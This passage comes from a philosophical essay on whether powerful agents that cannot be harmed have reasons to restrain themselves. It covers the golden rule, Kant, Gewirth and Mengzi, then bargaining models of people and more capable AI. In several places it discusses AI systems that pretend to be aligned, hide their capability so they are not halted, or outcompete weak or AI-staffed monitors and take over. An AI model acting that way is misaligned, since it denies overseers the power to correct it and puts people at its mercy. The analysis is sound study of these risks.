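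In an ordinary dilemma within one group, even selfish people vote for cooperation, because a binding vote makes them all better off. In this experiment, selfish people would vote to empty the pool. The economist Louis Putterman pointed out in an interview with Brown University (2014) that voting could work only because people had some concern for those who came later. The experiment is therefore good evidence that many people don't need a threat to show restraint. It is weaker evidence about how people treat the unborn, because the "future generations" were other living participants waiting for their turn.

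Members of one generation can also use their leverage over one another to protect the next. Lohse and Waichman (2020), in *The effects of contemporaneous peer punishment on cooperation with the future*, let people in a similar game punish others in their own generation. Groups that could not punish rarely provided for their successors. Allowing punishment made this more common, though not reliable. The punishers gained nothing when the next generation did well, so at least some of them must have cared about its welfare.

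That concern depends partly on who the successors are. *Ingroup favoritism and outgroup derogation in intergenerational cooperation* reports two studies with more than 3,000 participants, one of which compared Japan and China. People made more sustainable choices when they thought future members of their own group would benefit, and more selfish ones when they thought outsiders would.

Self-interest also has an effect. In *Having a stake in the future and perceived population density influence intergenerational cooperation* (2021), Chang, Kristensen and colleagues gave some participants a 50% chance of inheriting the pool, which generally led them to leave more. An immortal would be certain to inherit. *Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations* cites an experiment by Sherstyuk and colleagues in which long-term damage was harder to prevent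 when one generation succeeded another than when the same decision makers stayed on forever. The immortal in the cornfield therefore has a selfish reason to keep the soil fertile, but that gives it no reason to share the corn.

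## Imagined role reversal when one party cannot be hurt

The immortal in the cornfield has no selfish reason to share its corn with people it doesn't need. Role reversal might still give it a reason to share, since the method doesn't require the other party to be able to respond. But the result depends on what the agent minds. An agent that minds very little could imagine itself in its victims' place and find nothing to object to.

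### Whose wants count

Suppose an agent runs the house of an old man who lives alone. It doesn't mind people lying to it, because it checks everything for itself, and it doesn't mind people switching it off. It is considering falsely telling the man that his daughter will be on the noon train, to get him out of the way for a few hours. It is also considering putting something in his tea so that he dies in his sleep, because this would save it a lot of work.

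In the simplest version of the golden rule, the agent asks whether it would object if someone did these things to it. It would object to neither, so the rule permits both. George Bernard Shaw joked about this weakness in the maxims printed with his play *Man and Superman* (1903), advising people not to do to others as they would have others do to them, because "their tastes may not be the same". In *Imagining Yourself in Another's Shoes versus Extending Your Concern*, Eric Schwitzgebel (2025) gives the example of a host who loves cherry pie and serves it to a guest who loathes it. The stakes are much higher for the old man, who would die.

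Harry Gensler, who wrote *Ethics and the Golden Rule* (2013), regards this version as a fallacy. Under his own version, people should treat others only as they themselves consent to being treated in the same situation. A man with good hearing should therefore speak up when he talks to his deaf father, although he wouldn't want people to speak loudly to him.

The agent now has to imagine having the old man's stiff legs, his poor eyesight and his inability to check what it tells him. If it has any goals, it would not want to spend a cold hour on a platform waiting for someone who isn't coming, so it has a reason to object to the lie. It may still have no objection to the poisoned tea. Imagining his situation makes it vulnerable to lies but doesn't give it a wish to live, so if it keeps its own indifference to death, it won't mind being poisoned.

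In the third version, the agent judges by what the other person wants. The old man wants to know whether his daughter is coming, and he wants to wake up tomorrow, so this version forbids both acts.

The golden rule can't mean giving people whatever they want, since a thief wants your purse. Gensler deals with such cases by asking what I consent to now, rather than what I would say once I was in the other position. If a small child keeps putting his fingers into electrical sockets, his father can be willing now that someone should have stopped him at that age, even though he would have objected at the time. This answer is sensible in the father's case, but it makes the agent's present attitude decisive again, and an agent that cannot be hurt may be indifferent now to what would happen to it if it were an old man who wanted to live.

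The English philosopher R. M. Hare argued that the role reversal can be purely hypothetical. In *Freedom and Reason* (1963), he imagines that A owes money to B, B owes money to C, and the law lets creditors put debtors in prison. If B says he ought to have A imprisoned because A hasn't paid, he has to accept that C ought to have him imprisoned too. He doesn't want that, so he has a reason to withdraw the judgement. C doesn't have to exist, because B can be asked to consider the case in which he is the debtor.

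The argument works only if B dislikes the idea of prison. Hare later argued in *Moral Thinking* (1981) that anyone who fully understood another person's suffering would have to have an equally strong wish that it stop if he were that person. If so, the agent's indifference to the old man's death shows that it hasn't really imagined his position. Hare's claim is doubtful, because a doctor may know exactly how badly an addict wants a drug without wanting anyone to give it to her if she were addicted. Hare could reply that her wish to be healthy outweighs the craving she has imagined. But that reply describes a doctor who already cares, and it doesn't show that an agent with the same knowledge has to care.

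Imagination also becomes less reliable as the parties become less alike. Schwitzgebel asks what treat you would want if you were a prize-winning show poodle, and suspects there may be no fact about what "you" would want. It is easier to find out what such poodles like. Likewise, the agent can ask the old man what he wants. Cox (2015), in *Reframing Ethical Theory, Pedagogy, and Legislation to Bias Open Source AGI*, similarly criticizes golden-rule reasoning as "mono-logical", meaning that one party works out the answer alone.

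Judging by the other's wants gives the weaker party the most protection, but only if the stronger party does not shape those wants. The agent could spend a year telling the old man that he is a burden to his daughter until he asked for the tea himself. Hobbes's ninth law had the same weakness, since a ruler could satisfy it by persuading people that they deserved less than equal terms. The third version must therefore also require that the stronger party did not produce the wants it relies on.

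### Kant and the person who needs no help

Moral philosophers have written surprisingly little about the golden rule itself, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In a footnote to his *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant calls the negative form trivial. He says that it contains no duties to oneself and that a convicted criminal could use it to argue with the judge about to punish him. It also does not establish a duty of kindness, he argues, because many people would gladly agree to go without help if that excused them from giving any.

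Kant's test is to act only on a policy that you could will to be a universal law. He applies it to a prosperous man who sees others struggling and decides that it is no concern of his. The man won't rob them or envy them, but he won't help them either. Kant admits that the human race could survive under a law of such indifference. But he argues that nobody could will it, because the man will sometimes need other people's love and sympathy, and he would have deprived himself of all hope of getting them.

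Kant's argument sounds very like the bargain in the footnote, but it isn't about exchange, since he doesn't claim that people will refuse to help the man because he refused to help them. It does, however, rely on the man needing help.

Henry Sidgwick objected to this in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). He thought some people are so independent that they would put up with any hardship rather than accept help. Even if everyone wants help when trouble comes, a strong man who weighed his chances might easily conclude that he would do better if nobody helped anybody. Suppose he gives up 1 unit a year to help others and expects to need help worth 20 units once in fifty years. Help is then worth 0.4 units a year to him, so he would be 0.6 units a year better off under a law of indifference.

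In "Mutual Aid and Respect for Persons" (1984), the American philosopher Barbara Herman replied that Kant's argument is not a calculation of this kind. People can give up most aims that turn out to need help, as when a woman who can't climb a mountain alone takes up fishing instead. But no one can give up the things they need to have any aims at all, such as staying alive and being able to think, and no human being can be sure of keeping these without help. However good the strong man's odds are, Herman argues, he can't rationally agree in advance to go without help that he may need to keep acting.

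Sidgwick's strong man could borrow Hoekstra's point that people will cross a busy road for sweeter fruit. If that risk is reasonable, a small risk of dying without help might be too. Herman could reply, fairly convincingly, that crossing the road doesn't commit him to wanting everyone to leave him lying there if a cart hits him, whereas willing his refusal to help as a universal law, as Kant's test requires, would.

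Her reply depends on the fact that any human being might need help. Sidgwick's man only thinks he won't need it. An agent that really couldn't need help would lose nothing by willing that nobody ever help anybody, so its will would contain no conflict. As far as this argument goes, it would have no duty to help the old man if he fell on the stairs. The theory therefore relies on mutual vulnerability after all, although the agent's vulnerability here is to accidents and illness rather than to the people it would be helping.

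Kant's argument against false promises doesn't depend on need in this way. He considers a man who borrows money by falsely promising to repay it. If everyone in difficulty did this, nobody would believe such promises, and the man could not get money by making one. The argument also applies to a borrower whom nobody can deceive or punish, because he still relies on trust that his policy would destroy if everyone adopted it. It doesn't apply to a party that can take the money without asking, since that party doesn't rely on other people's trust.

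Kant further argues that people should never treat humanity merely as a means, but always also as an end in itself. To treat people fully as ends, he says, one has to make their aims to some extent one's own. If Kant is right, the agent should help the old man because he is a person, regardless of its own needs. But this relies on a separate premise about the worth of persons, which the agent can't derive from its own wants by imagining changing places.

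### Knowing what is right and being moved by it

Even in the third version, the agent can understand that poisoning the old man is wrong and still poison him. Swapping the pans of Hobbes's scale has the same limitation.

Imagining someone else's position seems to give an agent knowledge, and what the agent does with that knowledge seems to depend on what it already cares about. The exercise moves many people, but a skilled torturer also needs to know how the victim feels, and a confidence trickster has to imagine what a lonely widow would like to hear. Both may be better at role reversal than most kind people are.

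Hare accepted something like this. B is inconsistent only if he says he *ought* to put A in prison, not if he has A locked up without making a moral judgement about it.

The Greek historian Herodotus describes a ruler who rightly decided to give up power, then changed his mind. Maeandrius took over the island of Samos in about 522 BC after the death of the tyrant Polycrates, who had left him in charge. He told the assembled citizens that he would not do what he condemned in others. He had disliked seeing Polycrates lord it over his equals, so he was giving up power and making everyone equal before the law, and he asked only for some money and a priesthood. One citizen replied that he was a low-born pest who ought to account for the funds he had handled. Maeandrius decided that if he gave up power, someone else would make himself tyrant. He went back to the citadel, sent for the leading men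 one at a time as if to show them the accounts, and had them put in chains.

Maeandrius had learned what he would lose by acting on his reasoning, and he still had the guards. He had not found any mistake in the reasoning itself.

Role reversal therefore counts against the duty claim but not against the motive claim. If the right test is what the other party wants, the agent wrongs the old man by poisoning him, even though he could never have hurt it. The agent may still have no selfish reason to care.

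### Gewirth's argument from consistency

The American philosopher Alan Gewirth thought that an agent did not need to care about anyone else, because it would contradict itself if it ignored their rights. He made this argument in *Reason and Morality* (1978), and Kornai (2014), in *Bounding the impact of AGI*, summarises it. In a shortened form, it runs as follows:

1. I act voluntarily for some purpose, which I regard as good.
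2. I couldn't act for any purpose without freedom and a certain level of well-being, so I have to regard these as necessary goods.
3. I must therefore claim a right to them.
4. My reason for claiming this right is only that I am an agent with purposes.
5. Every other agent with purposes has the same reason, so I must grant them the same right.

Gewirth calls the result the principle of generic consistency, which requires every agent to act in accord with the rights of those it affects as well as its own. The principle resembles the golden rule but doesn't depend on the agent's tastes, because it covers only what anyone would need in order to act at all.

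The third step is the weakest. Suppose the baron who can live alone behind an unclimbable wall values his freedom highly. He can want to keep it without thinking that others would wrong him by trying to take it. A chess player wants to keep her queen but doesn't think her opponent has a duty to leave it alone. If the baron never claims a right, the later steps don't follow.

Gewirth replies that an agent who denies having the right must accept that other people may take away his freedom, and that nobody can accept this about something he regards as necessary. This is hard to reject for a farmer with a wooden door, who might well want to tell a gang of robbers that they have no right to come in. But the baron can say "you may try" without risking anything. So although Gewirth meant the argument to apply equally to every agent, it is least convincing for those with nothing to fear, whom it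 most needs to restrain.

The agent in the old man's house may be able to reject Gewirth's argument at an even earlier step. Since it doesn't mind being switched off, it might deny that its own continued activity is a necessary good. Gewirth would say it can't clean the house while it is switched off, so it must value staying on as long as it has that purpose. But perhaps it wants the house clean only while it is running, and doesn't care what happens afterwards.

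Kornai proposed using Gewirth's argument to restrain artificial general intelligence, meaning machines at least as capable as people at reasoning and acting on purpose. He thought no physical safeguard could be reliable enough. By his estimate, safety from an existential threat would require no more than one error in 10^64 logical operations, while the best measurements in physics are accurate to about 12 digits. Mathematics can provide firmer limits. No machine can square the circle with ruler and compass, however clever it is and whatever its goals. He suggested that if researchers could turn Gewirth's argument into a formal proof, they could bind machines to its conclusion in the same way.

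In 2018 the logicians David Fuenmayor and Christoph Benzmüller encoded a version of the argument in a computer program that checks proofs. Checking a proof can establish that a conclusion follows from its premises, but not that an agent has to accept those premises, so it can't settle the dispute over the baron, which is about a premise.

The comparison with geometry has a more basic problem. A machine can't square the circle even if it doesn't believe the theorem that this is impossible, but it can violate Gewirth's principle, though it contradicts itself by doing so. Kornai recognises this, saying that the pain of contradiction is "relatively mild" and that people live in contradiction all the time. He also cites Robert Nozick's point that a philosopher can offer only rational reasons for being rational. Another critic, E. J. Bond, complained that Gewirth would turn wickedness into "a kind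 of intellectual incompetence". Kornai welcomes that description because it would mean that more competent machines could be expected to restrain less competent ones. But this is a hope about what the more competent machines would want to do, and the proof was supposed to make such hopes unnecessary.

Kornai also worries about who would count as an agent. People tend to treat goldfish as simple mechanisms, with no purposes that anyone has to respect. A machine might accept every step of the proof and still classify humans the same way. Gewirth's principle would then not restrain it, because it would not count humans as agents with rights.

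### Rules for unequals

Some versions of the golden rule are written specifically for parties of unequal power. In the forty-seventh of his *Moral Letters to Lucilius*, Seneca asks slave owners to treat their slaves as they would want their own superiors to treat them, rather than to imagine being their own slaves. This is much easier for a proud man to do. A Roman senator might not be able to picture himself carrying dishes, but he would know what it was like to wait for a word from the emperor.

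Seneca imagines a master objecting that he has no one above him, and replies that the man is still young and may have a master yet. Hecuba, the queen of Troy in Greek legend, became a slave in old age, and Plato was said to have been sold as one. Seneca spent years as an adviser to the emperor Nero, who eventually ordered him to kill himself.

His reply gives the master two reasons to be kind. First, he would want kindness from a superior, which is true even if he never has one. Second, he may end up in someone else's power, so he has a selfish interest in how masters behave. The second reason would not apply to an agent certain of never being in that position, and it is rather weak even for a Roman, since being kind to his own slaves would do little to make a future owner kind to him.

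A modern version of Seneca's rule is called the "meta-golden rule". In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) credits it to the British statistician I. J. Good and paraphrases it in almost the same words Seneca used, though he says he could not find where Good had stated it. Vinge was writing about the arrival of machines more intelligent than people, which would make people the inferiors.

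Good (1962) does not tell a machine to be kind to its inferiors in the hope that its own superiors will be kind to it, although *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* is the essay where one might most expect to find that advice. The attribution to Good therefore rests on Vinge's memory. In the essay, Good predicts that a machine as intelligent as a gifted human being could design a much better one, and that science would then advance explosively. He considers whether a selfish machine might refuse to design its own replacement, and suggests letting it improve itself instead. He wants the United Nations to control a single such machine, because several might come into conflict.

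Nick Bostrom's draft *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024) argues that human civilisation probably isn't alone, and that some being or group of beings, which he calls the cosmic host, may have preferences that prevail on the largest scale. The host might consist of civilisations that span galaxies, superintelligent machines, gods, or people running a computer simulation of our world. If its members have norms, Bostrom thinks we have prudential reasons to follow them, because the host may affect what happens to us. We may also have moral reasons, just as someone sharing a sleeping compartment on a train should leave the window open if everyone else wants it open, even if he is strong enough to shut it.

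Bostrom's idea is mainly about deference to those above, although people sometimes group it with the meta-golden rule. He says that a good cosmic citizen would be cooperative and respect the interests of others, but also that an exclusive focus on the welfare of human beings and other creatures on Earth might be "objectionable and unwise". One of the ways he lists in which the host might weigh different parties' wishes gives more votes to more powerful civilisations. A strong agent that read his draft would find good reasons to be modest, but no clear instruction to be kind to the weak.

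### A wager on stronger beings

A strong agent could still treat the possibility of a stronger one as a gamble. *Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations*, a post on an online forum, describes people who deliberately set up such a gamble by simulating an agent that believes it has absolute power and watching how it treats weaker agents. If it leaves them some resources, the simulators introduce themselves and give it more of their own resources. If it is harsh, they are less generous, but they don't punish it severely because they may be in a test themselves.

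Suppose restraint towards a weaker party costs an agent 1 unit, and a stronger being that disapproves of harshness would take 1,000 units from it. Let p be the chance that such a being exists, notices and responds in this way. There may also be beings that despise softness, so let s be the chance that restraint brings the same loss. Restraint pays on average only if

1,000(p − s) > 1,

which means that the net chance, p − s, has to be greater than 0.001. If p is 0.003 and s is 0.001, restraint gains the agent 1 unit on average. If p falls to 0.0015, restraint loses it half a unit. And if p and s are equal, the agent loses 1 unit however large the possible punishment is.

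The wager also depends on how much the agent gives up by showing restraint, so at best it supports small mercies. A very powerful agent might lose almost nothing by sparing a village, but it might lose 100 units by leaving people half of everything, and the net chance would then have to exceed one in ten.

Raising the stakes helps less than it seems to. If the possible loss is a million units, a net chance of one in a million is enough, but the agent then has to know to six decimal places whether p is greater than s for beings it has never met. The seventeenth-century French mathematician Blaise Pascal ran into this difficulty when he argued that people should bet on God's existence because they had so much to gain. Denis Diderot replied that an imam could reason in the same way, and the two bettors would have to live by different rules.

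One reason to think kindness is safer, given in the karma post, is that human beings value divine justice for its own sake, so at least one species might run such tests if it ever could. It is also hard to see why many beings would bother to punish mercy. But the Athenian envoys at Melos thought mercy would look like weakness, and a stronger being might be looking for capable allies. *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (2026) suggests that the moral views of beings more advanced than people may vary more widely than ours, with some much better than we can imagine and others much more malicious. If so, p and s could both be larger than human behaviour suggests, and the difference between them would be no clearer.

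The same paper proposes a reason for restraint that doesn't involve stronger beings. Under its "insurance or uncertainty principle", advanced beings would protect older species because they realised that certain qualities could otherwise be lost. That might well motivate a careful agent, but only to preserve enough of each species to keep those qualities, just as someone can preserve a variety of apple by keeping a few trees and some seeds while cutting down the rest of the orchard.

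Bostrom notes that some prudential reasons for following cosmic norms depend on uncertainty, and may no longer hold once an agent knows more about its position. The karma post argues that this uncertainty can last, since an agent that seems to have absolute power may be in a convincing simulation. However, this argument works only if the agent thinks of that possibility and takes it seriously. *acausal normalcy*, a post about norms among agents that can reason about each other but never meet, expresses doubt that such norms are compelling enough for AI systems to discover and obey them automatically.

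If the wager works, it does so by making the strong agent vulnerable again. The agent restrains itself because it thinks its conduct might bring it harm. This fits the motive claim, except that the power the agent fears is imagined, while Hobbes required a real one.

### Extending care that already exists

These arguments all start from what an agent wants for itself. Mengzi, a Confucian philosopher in fourth-century BC China, started from what people already feel for others. He said that anyone who suddenly saw a child about to fall into a well would feel alarm and compassion, without thinking of their own reputation, the parents' gratitude or the unpleasant sound of the child's cries. He calls this feeling only a "sprout" of benevolence, which people have to cultivate, and Schwitzgebel stresses that Mengzi doesn't say everyone would save the child.

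Mengzi advised King Xuan, the despotic ruler of the powerful state of Qi. When the king invaded the neighbouring state of Yan, the people there welcomed his army with baskets of food and pots of soup, but he had many of them bound and killed. He probably had less to fear from the people he harmed than most rulers did.

King Xuan of Qi asked Mengzi whether a man like him could care for his people. Mengzi reminded him of an ox he had seen being led to slaughter for a ceremony that required its blood. The king couldn't bear its frightened look, so he had told his servants to spare it and use a sheep instead. His subjects thought he was being cheap. Mengzi took the incident as evidence that the king could feel compassion, and told him that if he could feel it for an ox, he could feel it for his people. He advised the king to treat the old people in his own family as they deserved, and then to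 do the same for the old people in other families.

Schwitzgebel contrasts the golden rule with what he calls Mengzian extension. With the golden rule, I work out what I would want in your position and give it to you. With extension, I notice that I want something for a person close to me, recognise that you are like that person in the relevant way, and so want it for you too. The king never has to picture himself as an ox or a peasant. Schwitzgebel also finds it slightly self-centred to treat every moral question as a question about what I would want.

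We have a little evidence about which approach moves people more. Schwitzgebel and his colleagues collected 90 short arguments for giving to charity and showed them to people online, who could then donate part of a surprise $10 bonus. People gave an average of $3.29 after the eight arguments that asked them to imagine another perspective, compared with $3.43 after the others, so there was no sign of an effect. They gave $3.86 after six arguments that used Mengzian extension, compared with $3.38 after the others.

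In one successful argument, Matthew Lindauer and Peter Singer pointed out that $25 could save a child in a poor country from going blind, and that most parents would pay at least $25,000 to save their own child's sight. They argued that another child's suffering must matter more than a thousandth as much. But the researchers picked out the six extension arguments only after seeing the results, and six is too few to rule out that the donations depended on something else about the arguments, such as how well they were written. The study gives reason to test the idea properly, but it doesn't show that the idea works.

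Mengzi's approach has an advantage for a party that nobody can hurt, because such a party could still care about someone even if it has no fear or pain of its own to draw on when it imagines changing places. If the agent in the old man's house were fond of his daughter, it could notice that he, like her, does not want to be poisoned.

Schwitzgebel notes the translator Bryan Van Norden's observation that if only consistency mattered, a person could achieve it by caring less about those nearby instead of extending that care to others. The king could have made his feelings consistent by letting the ox die. Mengzi relies on the king wanting to keep the better feeling, not merely to avoid contradiction, and Gewirth's argument could not supply that desire either.

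Extending concern also requires judging who is relevantly similar. A being that cared only about its equals might see the weak as different in the way that matters, much as Europeans did when they left Ethiopians out of the ban on gas. Mengzi could reply that the king had been moved by an ox, which was far less like him than his subjects were. That reply is strong against a king who has already spared an ox, but an agent that has never cared about anyone has no concern to extend.

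## People and more capable AI

Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have taken up Brian Barry's worry about meeting a species with better technology, asking how people would fare alongside far more capable machines. Some hope that people and AI will keep needing each other and will therefore treat each other well. Mohseni (2026) tests this hope with a bargaining model in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*. He defines an AI's preferences as the goals its behaviour reliably serves, and makes no claim about whether it has feelings.

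### What leverage can secure

In the model, people and an AI divide a stock of resources such as land, energy and materials, with people getting a fraction x and the AI keeping the rest. The AI's capability, κ, is how much it could produce towards its own goal if it had all the resources and people's full cooperation. Its independence, θ, is the fraction of its productivity that would remain if people stopped supporting it, and ranges from 0, where it can produce nothing without them, to 1, where it doesn't need them at all. If bargaining fails, people may also be able to do damage equal to a fraction γ of κ.

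Suppose the AI cares nothing for people. If it makes a deal with them, it produces κ(1 − x). Without a deal it has all the resources but works less well and suffers the damage, which leaves it with κθ − κγ. It therefore prefers a deal only if

x < 1 − θ + γ.

Let x_h be the share people need to be as well off as they were before AI. This can be much less than 1, because AI lets people do more with the same resources. An AI that doesn't care about them will leave them that much only if

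x_h < 1 − θ + γ.

The right side adds up the two kinds of leverage the weaker farmer had over his neighbour. The help people can withhold is worth 1 − θ, and the harm they can inflict is worth γ. If people need a fifth of the resources, x_h is 0.2, and some examples look like this:

| Independence (θ) | Damage people can do (γ) | Limit on what the AI would leave them | Could people get 0.2? |
|---|---|---|---|
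| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | yes |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | no |
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.25 | yes |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.15 | no |

Capability cancels out of the condition, so a more capable AI is no more dangerous in this model if it depends on people just as much and they can destroy the same fraction of its output. But Mohseni expects capability to erode both kinds of leverage. Machines that could do every human job, and robots that could mine the minerals and build the chips, would push θ towards 1. And because γ is a fraction of what the AI can produce, the same damage matters less to a more productive AI. If people could destroy 50 units of a fully independent AI's output, they would destroy half of it when κ is 100 but a twentieth when κ is 1,000. With x_h at 0.2, they would lose their protection once κ reached 250.

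Mohseni assumes these trends without proving them. If people keep finding new tasks that AI systems need them for, θ may never reach 1. American horses and mules did not find new tasks, and Mohseni notes that most of them disappeared once tractors and motor vehicles replaced them.

People may get bad terms even from an AI that needs them, because bargaining guarantees each side only its disagreement point, which is what it would have if bargaining broke down. A breakdown could leave people worse off than before AI, since they might lose land or energy they used to have. An AI with overwhelming bargaining power would give people just enough resources to keep them working, even if it could do nothing without them. If that took 5% of the resources and x_h were still 0.2, people would have about a third of their pre-AI welfare under Mohseni's formula for human welfare, provided that a breakdown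 would leave them with even less.

Several AIs competing for human workers would drive wages up, but never above what the workers add. Workers also compete with one another. If any of a thousand technicians can do a job, the AI can hire whoever asks for the least, so the people with leverage are those who control something it can't get elsewhere. In one of Mohseni's examples, a twentieth of the population controls what the AI depends on, such as the supply of chips. Even if the AI doesn't care about this group at all, the group stays better off than before AI until θ passes 0.92. Everyone else already needs the AI to care about them a good deal to stay better off when θ is 0.5. However, Mohseni also assumed that everyone else has less bargaining power and more to lose from conflict, and the gap comes from those assumptions.

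### How much an independent AI would have to care

When θ is 1 and γ is 0, anything the AI leaves to people is a gift. Mohseni measures the AI's willingness to give by its alignment, α, the weight it puts on people's welfare. It puts the remaining weight, 1 − α, on its own goal.

Leaving people the share x_h costs the AI κx_h of its own output. In return, people get b_H, the welfare they had before AI. The AI is willing to do this only if αb_H is at least (1 − α)κx_h, which gives

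α ≥ κx_h / (κx_h + b_H).

Mohseni sets b_H at about 0.632. If x_h is 0.2, α must be at least 0.24 when κ is 1, 0.76 when κ is 10 and 0.97 when κ is 100. These minimums apply to any way of bargaining. If the AI has all the bargaining power, his formula requires about 0.98 when κ is 100.

The figure of 0.97 depends on the units. If we multiply every measure of human welfare by a hundred, b_H becomes 63.2 and the same situation requires an α of only 0.24. Mohseni acknowledges this and claims only that, for any fixed choice of units, the required α approaches 1 as capability grows.

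That claim depends on the AI's goals being insatiable, so that an extra acre or kilowatt becomes ever more valuable to it compared with what people would gain. This might be true of an AI that wants to make as many paperclips as possible, but not of one that wants to prove a fixed list of theorems, since after a certain point more land wouldn't help it. Mohseni also solved his model for thousands of combinations of numbers. When the AI was highly independent and in a very strong position, the median α required was 0.984 if the value of its goal grew with its capability, but 0.511 if it didn't. These figures depend on the ranges he chose, so they are not forecasts.

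Economic growth could also reduce the share of resources that people need. If AI made resources so productive that people needed only 0.002 of them when κ was 100, the required α would fall back to 0.24. Mohseni accepts this but doubts that technology can keep reducing people's need for land, food and energy as fast as an open-ended AI finds uses for them. Needing less also doesn't help people if α is 0, because the AI then gains nothing by leaving them even 0.002.

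### Would an independent AI bother to harm people?

*Consider granting AIs freedom* (Barnett 2024) takes a more hopeful view of misaligned AI. Mohseni reports Barnett's argument that an AI that no longer needs people also has less reason to harm them, because as a group loses power, others can destroy it more easily but have less to gain by doing so. Barnett compares people in this position to today's hunter-gatherers, who almost never get in the way of anyone else's plans. If hunter-gatherers ran the world's major governments, people who disliked their policies might have reason to fight them.

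People who can do no damage give a stronger party no reason to strike first out of fear, which removes one of Hobbes's causes of war. But Hobbes's people also fight over things they both want, as farmers and hunter-gatherers both wanted the best land. Mohseni cites the economics writer Noah Smith, who thinks most people may keep well-paid jobs even if AI is better than they are at everything. Smith makes an exception for a world in which energy can be turned into more computing. Letting people starve and using the energy they would have used to make more AI could then be profitable, even if nobody hated them.

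Mohseni agrees that people would keep what they had if an AI could get everything it wanted without taking anything of theirs. He argues that even then, people might need the AI to care about them to some extent, because they may want to be able to correct it as well as live comfortably. An AI that wants to finish a limited project may be willing to leave them most of the world but not to let them change the project.

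Barnett considers whether more capable AIs would treat people as people treat wild animals, which they kill when they clear a forest, and gives several reasons to expect better treatment. People can negotiate and keep agreements, and they might enhance their own abilities. AIs might also protect less capable agents because newer AIs will one day surpass them too, much as people protect the elderly partly because they expect to grow old. This last reason is weak, like Seneca's warning to slave owners, because an AI that spares people today does little to bind its successors.

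Others hope that a large number of AIs would keep one another in check. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that AIs would value the law as protection against each other, and that none would try to dominate in a world of many AIs with secure legal rights. This is close to Hobbes's point about alliances, and it plausibly describes how AIs might treat one another, but it doesn't explain why they would include people. The able workers in the sick-pay scheme were slightly better off leaving out the colleague who could never contribute, and AIs would gain in the same way by sharing resources only among themselves.

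Mohseni's model suggests when competing AIs would protect people. Suppose several variants of an AI compete, and those that keep more resources spread faster. Aligned variants leave 20% of their resources to people, and misaligned variants leave nothing. If monitors catch half of the misaligned variants and take 30% of their resources, misaligned variants lose 15% on average. This is less than the 20% that aligned variants give up, so misaligned variants spread faster.

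Stricter monitoring can stop misaligned variants, but it matters who the monitors are. Suppose monitors take half of a cheat's resources and would catch 80% of cheats if every AI were aligned. Cheats would then lose 40% of their resources on average, which is more than enough to stop them. But if the monitors are drawn from the AI population, they become less reliable as misaligned variants spread. Once these variants make up more than half the population, the average penalty falls below 20%, which is too small to stop them from taking over. AIs can therefore protect people by policing each other if most of them are already aligned, but otherwise someone else has to do the policing.

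### Giving AIs something to lose

The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to make contracts and own property. In their basic model, people and an AI each decide whether to attack. Each gets 3,000 units if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) reaches a similar result with a game in which people either trust an AI or shut it down first. If the AI would do at least as well by fighting people who trust it as by cooperating with them, there is no stable peace, because people who foresee this will shut it down.

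Salib and Goldstein hope that trade will change the calculation. Suppose peace also lets the AI earn t units a year by trading with people, and its discount factor is 0.9. The trade is then worth 10t to it in total. Attacking peaceful people would gain it 2,000 units but end the trade, so peace is better if t is more than 200. The same applies to people. Peace is then possible but not guaranteed, because a side that expects an attack does better to fight back.

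Trade can keep the peace between people and AI only while both gain from it. Mohseni points out that an AI's gains from trading with people shrink to nothing as it stops depending on them. Salib and Goldstein leave such systems out of their proposal because the most capable AIs "may simply not need anything from humans". The proposal could therefore help with AIs that are roughly as powerful as people, and perhaps give people more time before stronger ones arrive.

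Rights may also make AIs more honest. *Consider granting AIs freedom* argues that AIs without legal freedoms are always at the mercy of whoever controls them, which gives misaligned ones a reason to pretend to be aligned. But a critic of Barnett's proposal observed that any legal limit on AIs gives them a similar reason to deceive. For example, an AI that may own property but not pollute has a reason to hide its pollution.

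An AI that owns property has something a court can take away, which should make it easier to deter. *Against Coercion* proposes that an AI own its weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, and the computers it runs on, with a right as inalienable as a person's right to bodily integrity. The AI would then have less reason to attack people out of fear that they will switch it off, but people would also lose one of the greatest harms they could threaten it with, which would reduce γ. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that a shutdown procedure can coexist with AI rights, with due process to protect the AI, and would be at least as safe as one in a world where AIs had no rights. That seems better for the weaker side as long as the switch works, since a switch that the AI could disable would add nothing to γ.

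The proposals also depend on someone being able to enforce the law later. A party that is growing stronger cannot easily make a credible promise to keep today's terms, because it will soon have less reason to keep them. Mohseni shows that people who foresee this may halt the development of an AI, even though both sides would do better if the AI could be held to a promise. He recommends building ways to make such promises binding while people still have the power to halt development. Programs that can read each other's code, like those in Tennenholtz's model, would be one way to do this if people could check that the AI was running the program it showed them.

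Threatening to halt every highly capable AI can backfire, though. In another of Mohseni's models, people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, because they can't tell which ones are aligned. If hiding capability is easy enough, an aligned AI has as much reason to do it as a misaligned one, and testing doesn't help people tell the two apart.

### Machines with needs of their own

In 2019 the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed building vulnerability into machines. Their paper, *Homeostasis and Soft Robotics in the Design of Feeling Machines*, describes robots made of soft materials that can tear, with sensors that register damage. Such a robot would have to keep its internal condition within safe limits, as an animal does with its temperature and blood sugar. Man and Damasio thought it might come to have something like feelings, and therefore care about what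 it did. They mainly wanted to make machines more intelligent, but they also suggested that robots would behave well if their feelings were linked to those of others.

Later work has tried parts of this idea in software. In 2022 Man, Damasio and Hartmut Neven described an image-recognition program whose ability to learn rose or fell according to the images it processed. It adapted better than an ordinary program when the correct labels kept changing. In *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024), Naoto Yoshida and Man trained simulated agents that had to maintain their own energy. The agents learned to help a partner when the partner's distress directly worsened their own condition, but not when they could only see that the partner was in need.

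That result comes from very simple simulated worlds, but it fits the case of the torturer, who also knows exactly how his victim feels. The agents already had needs of their own, but those needs alone didn't make them kind. They became kind when the researchers linked one agent's condition to the other's.

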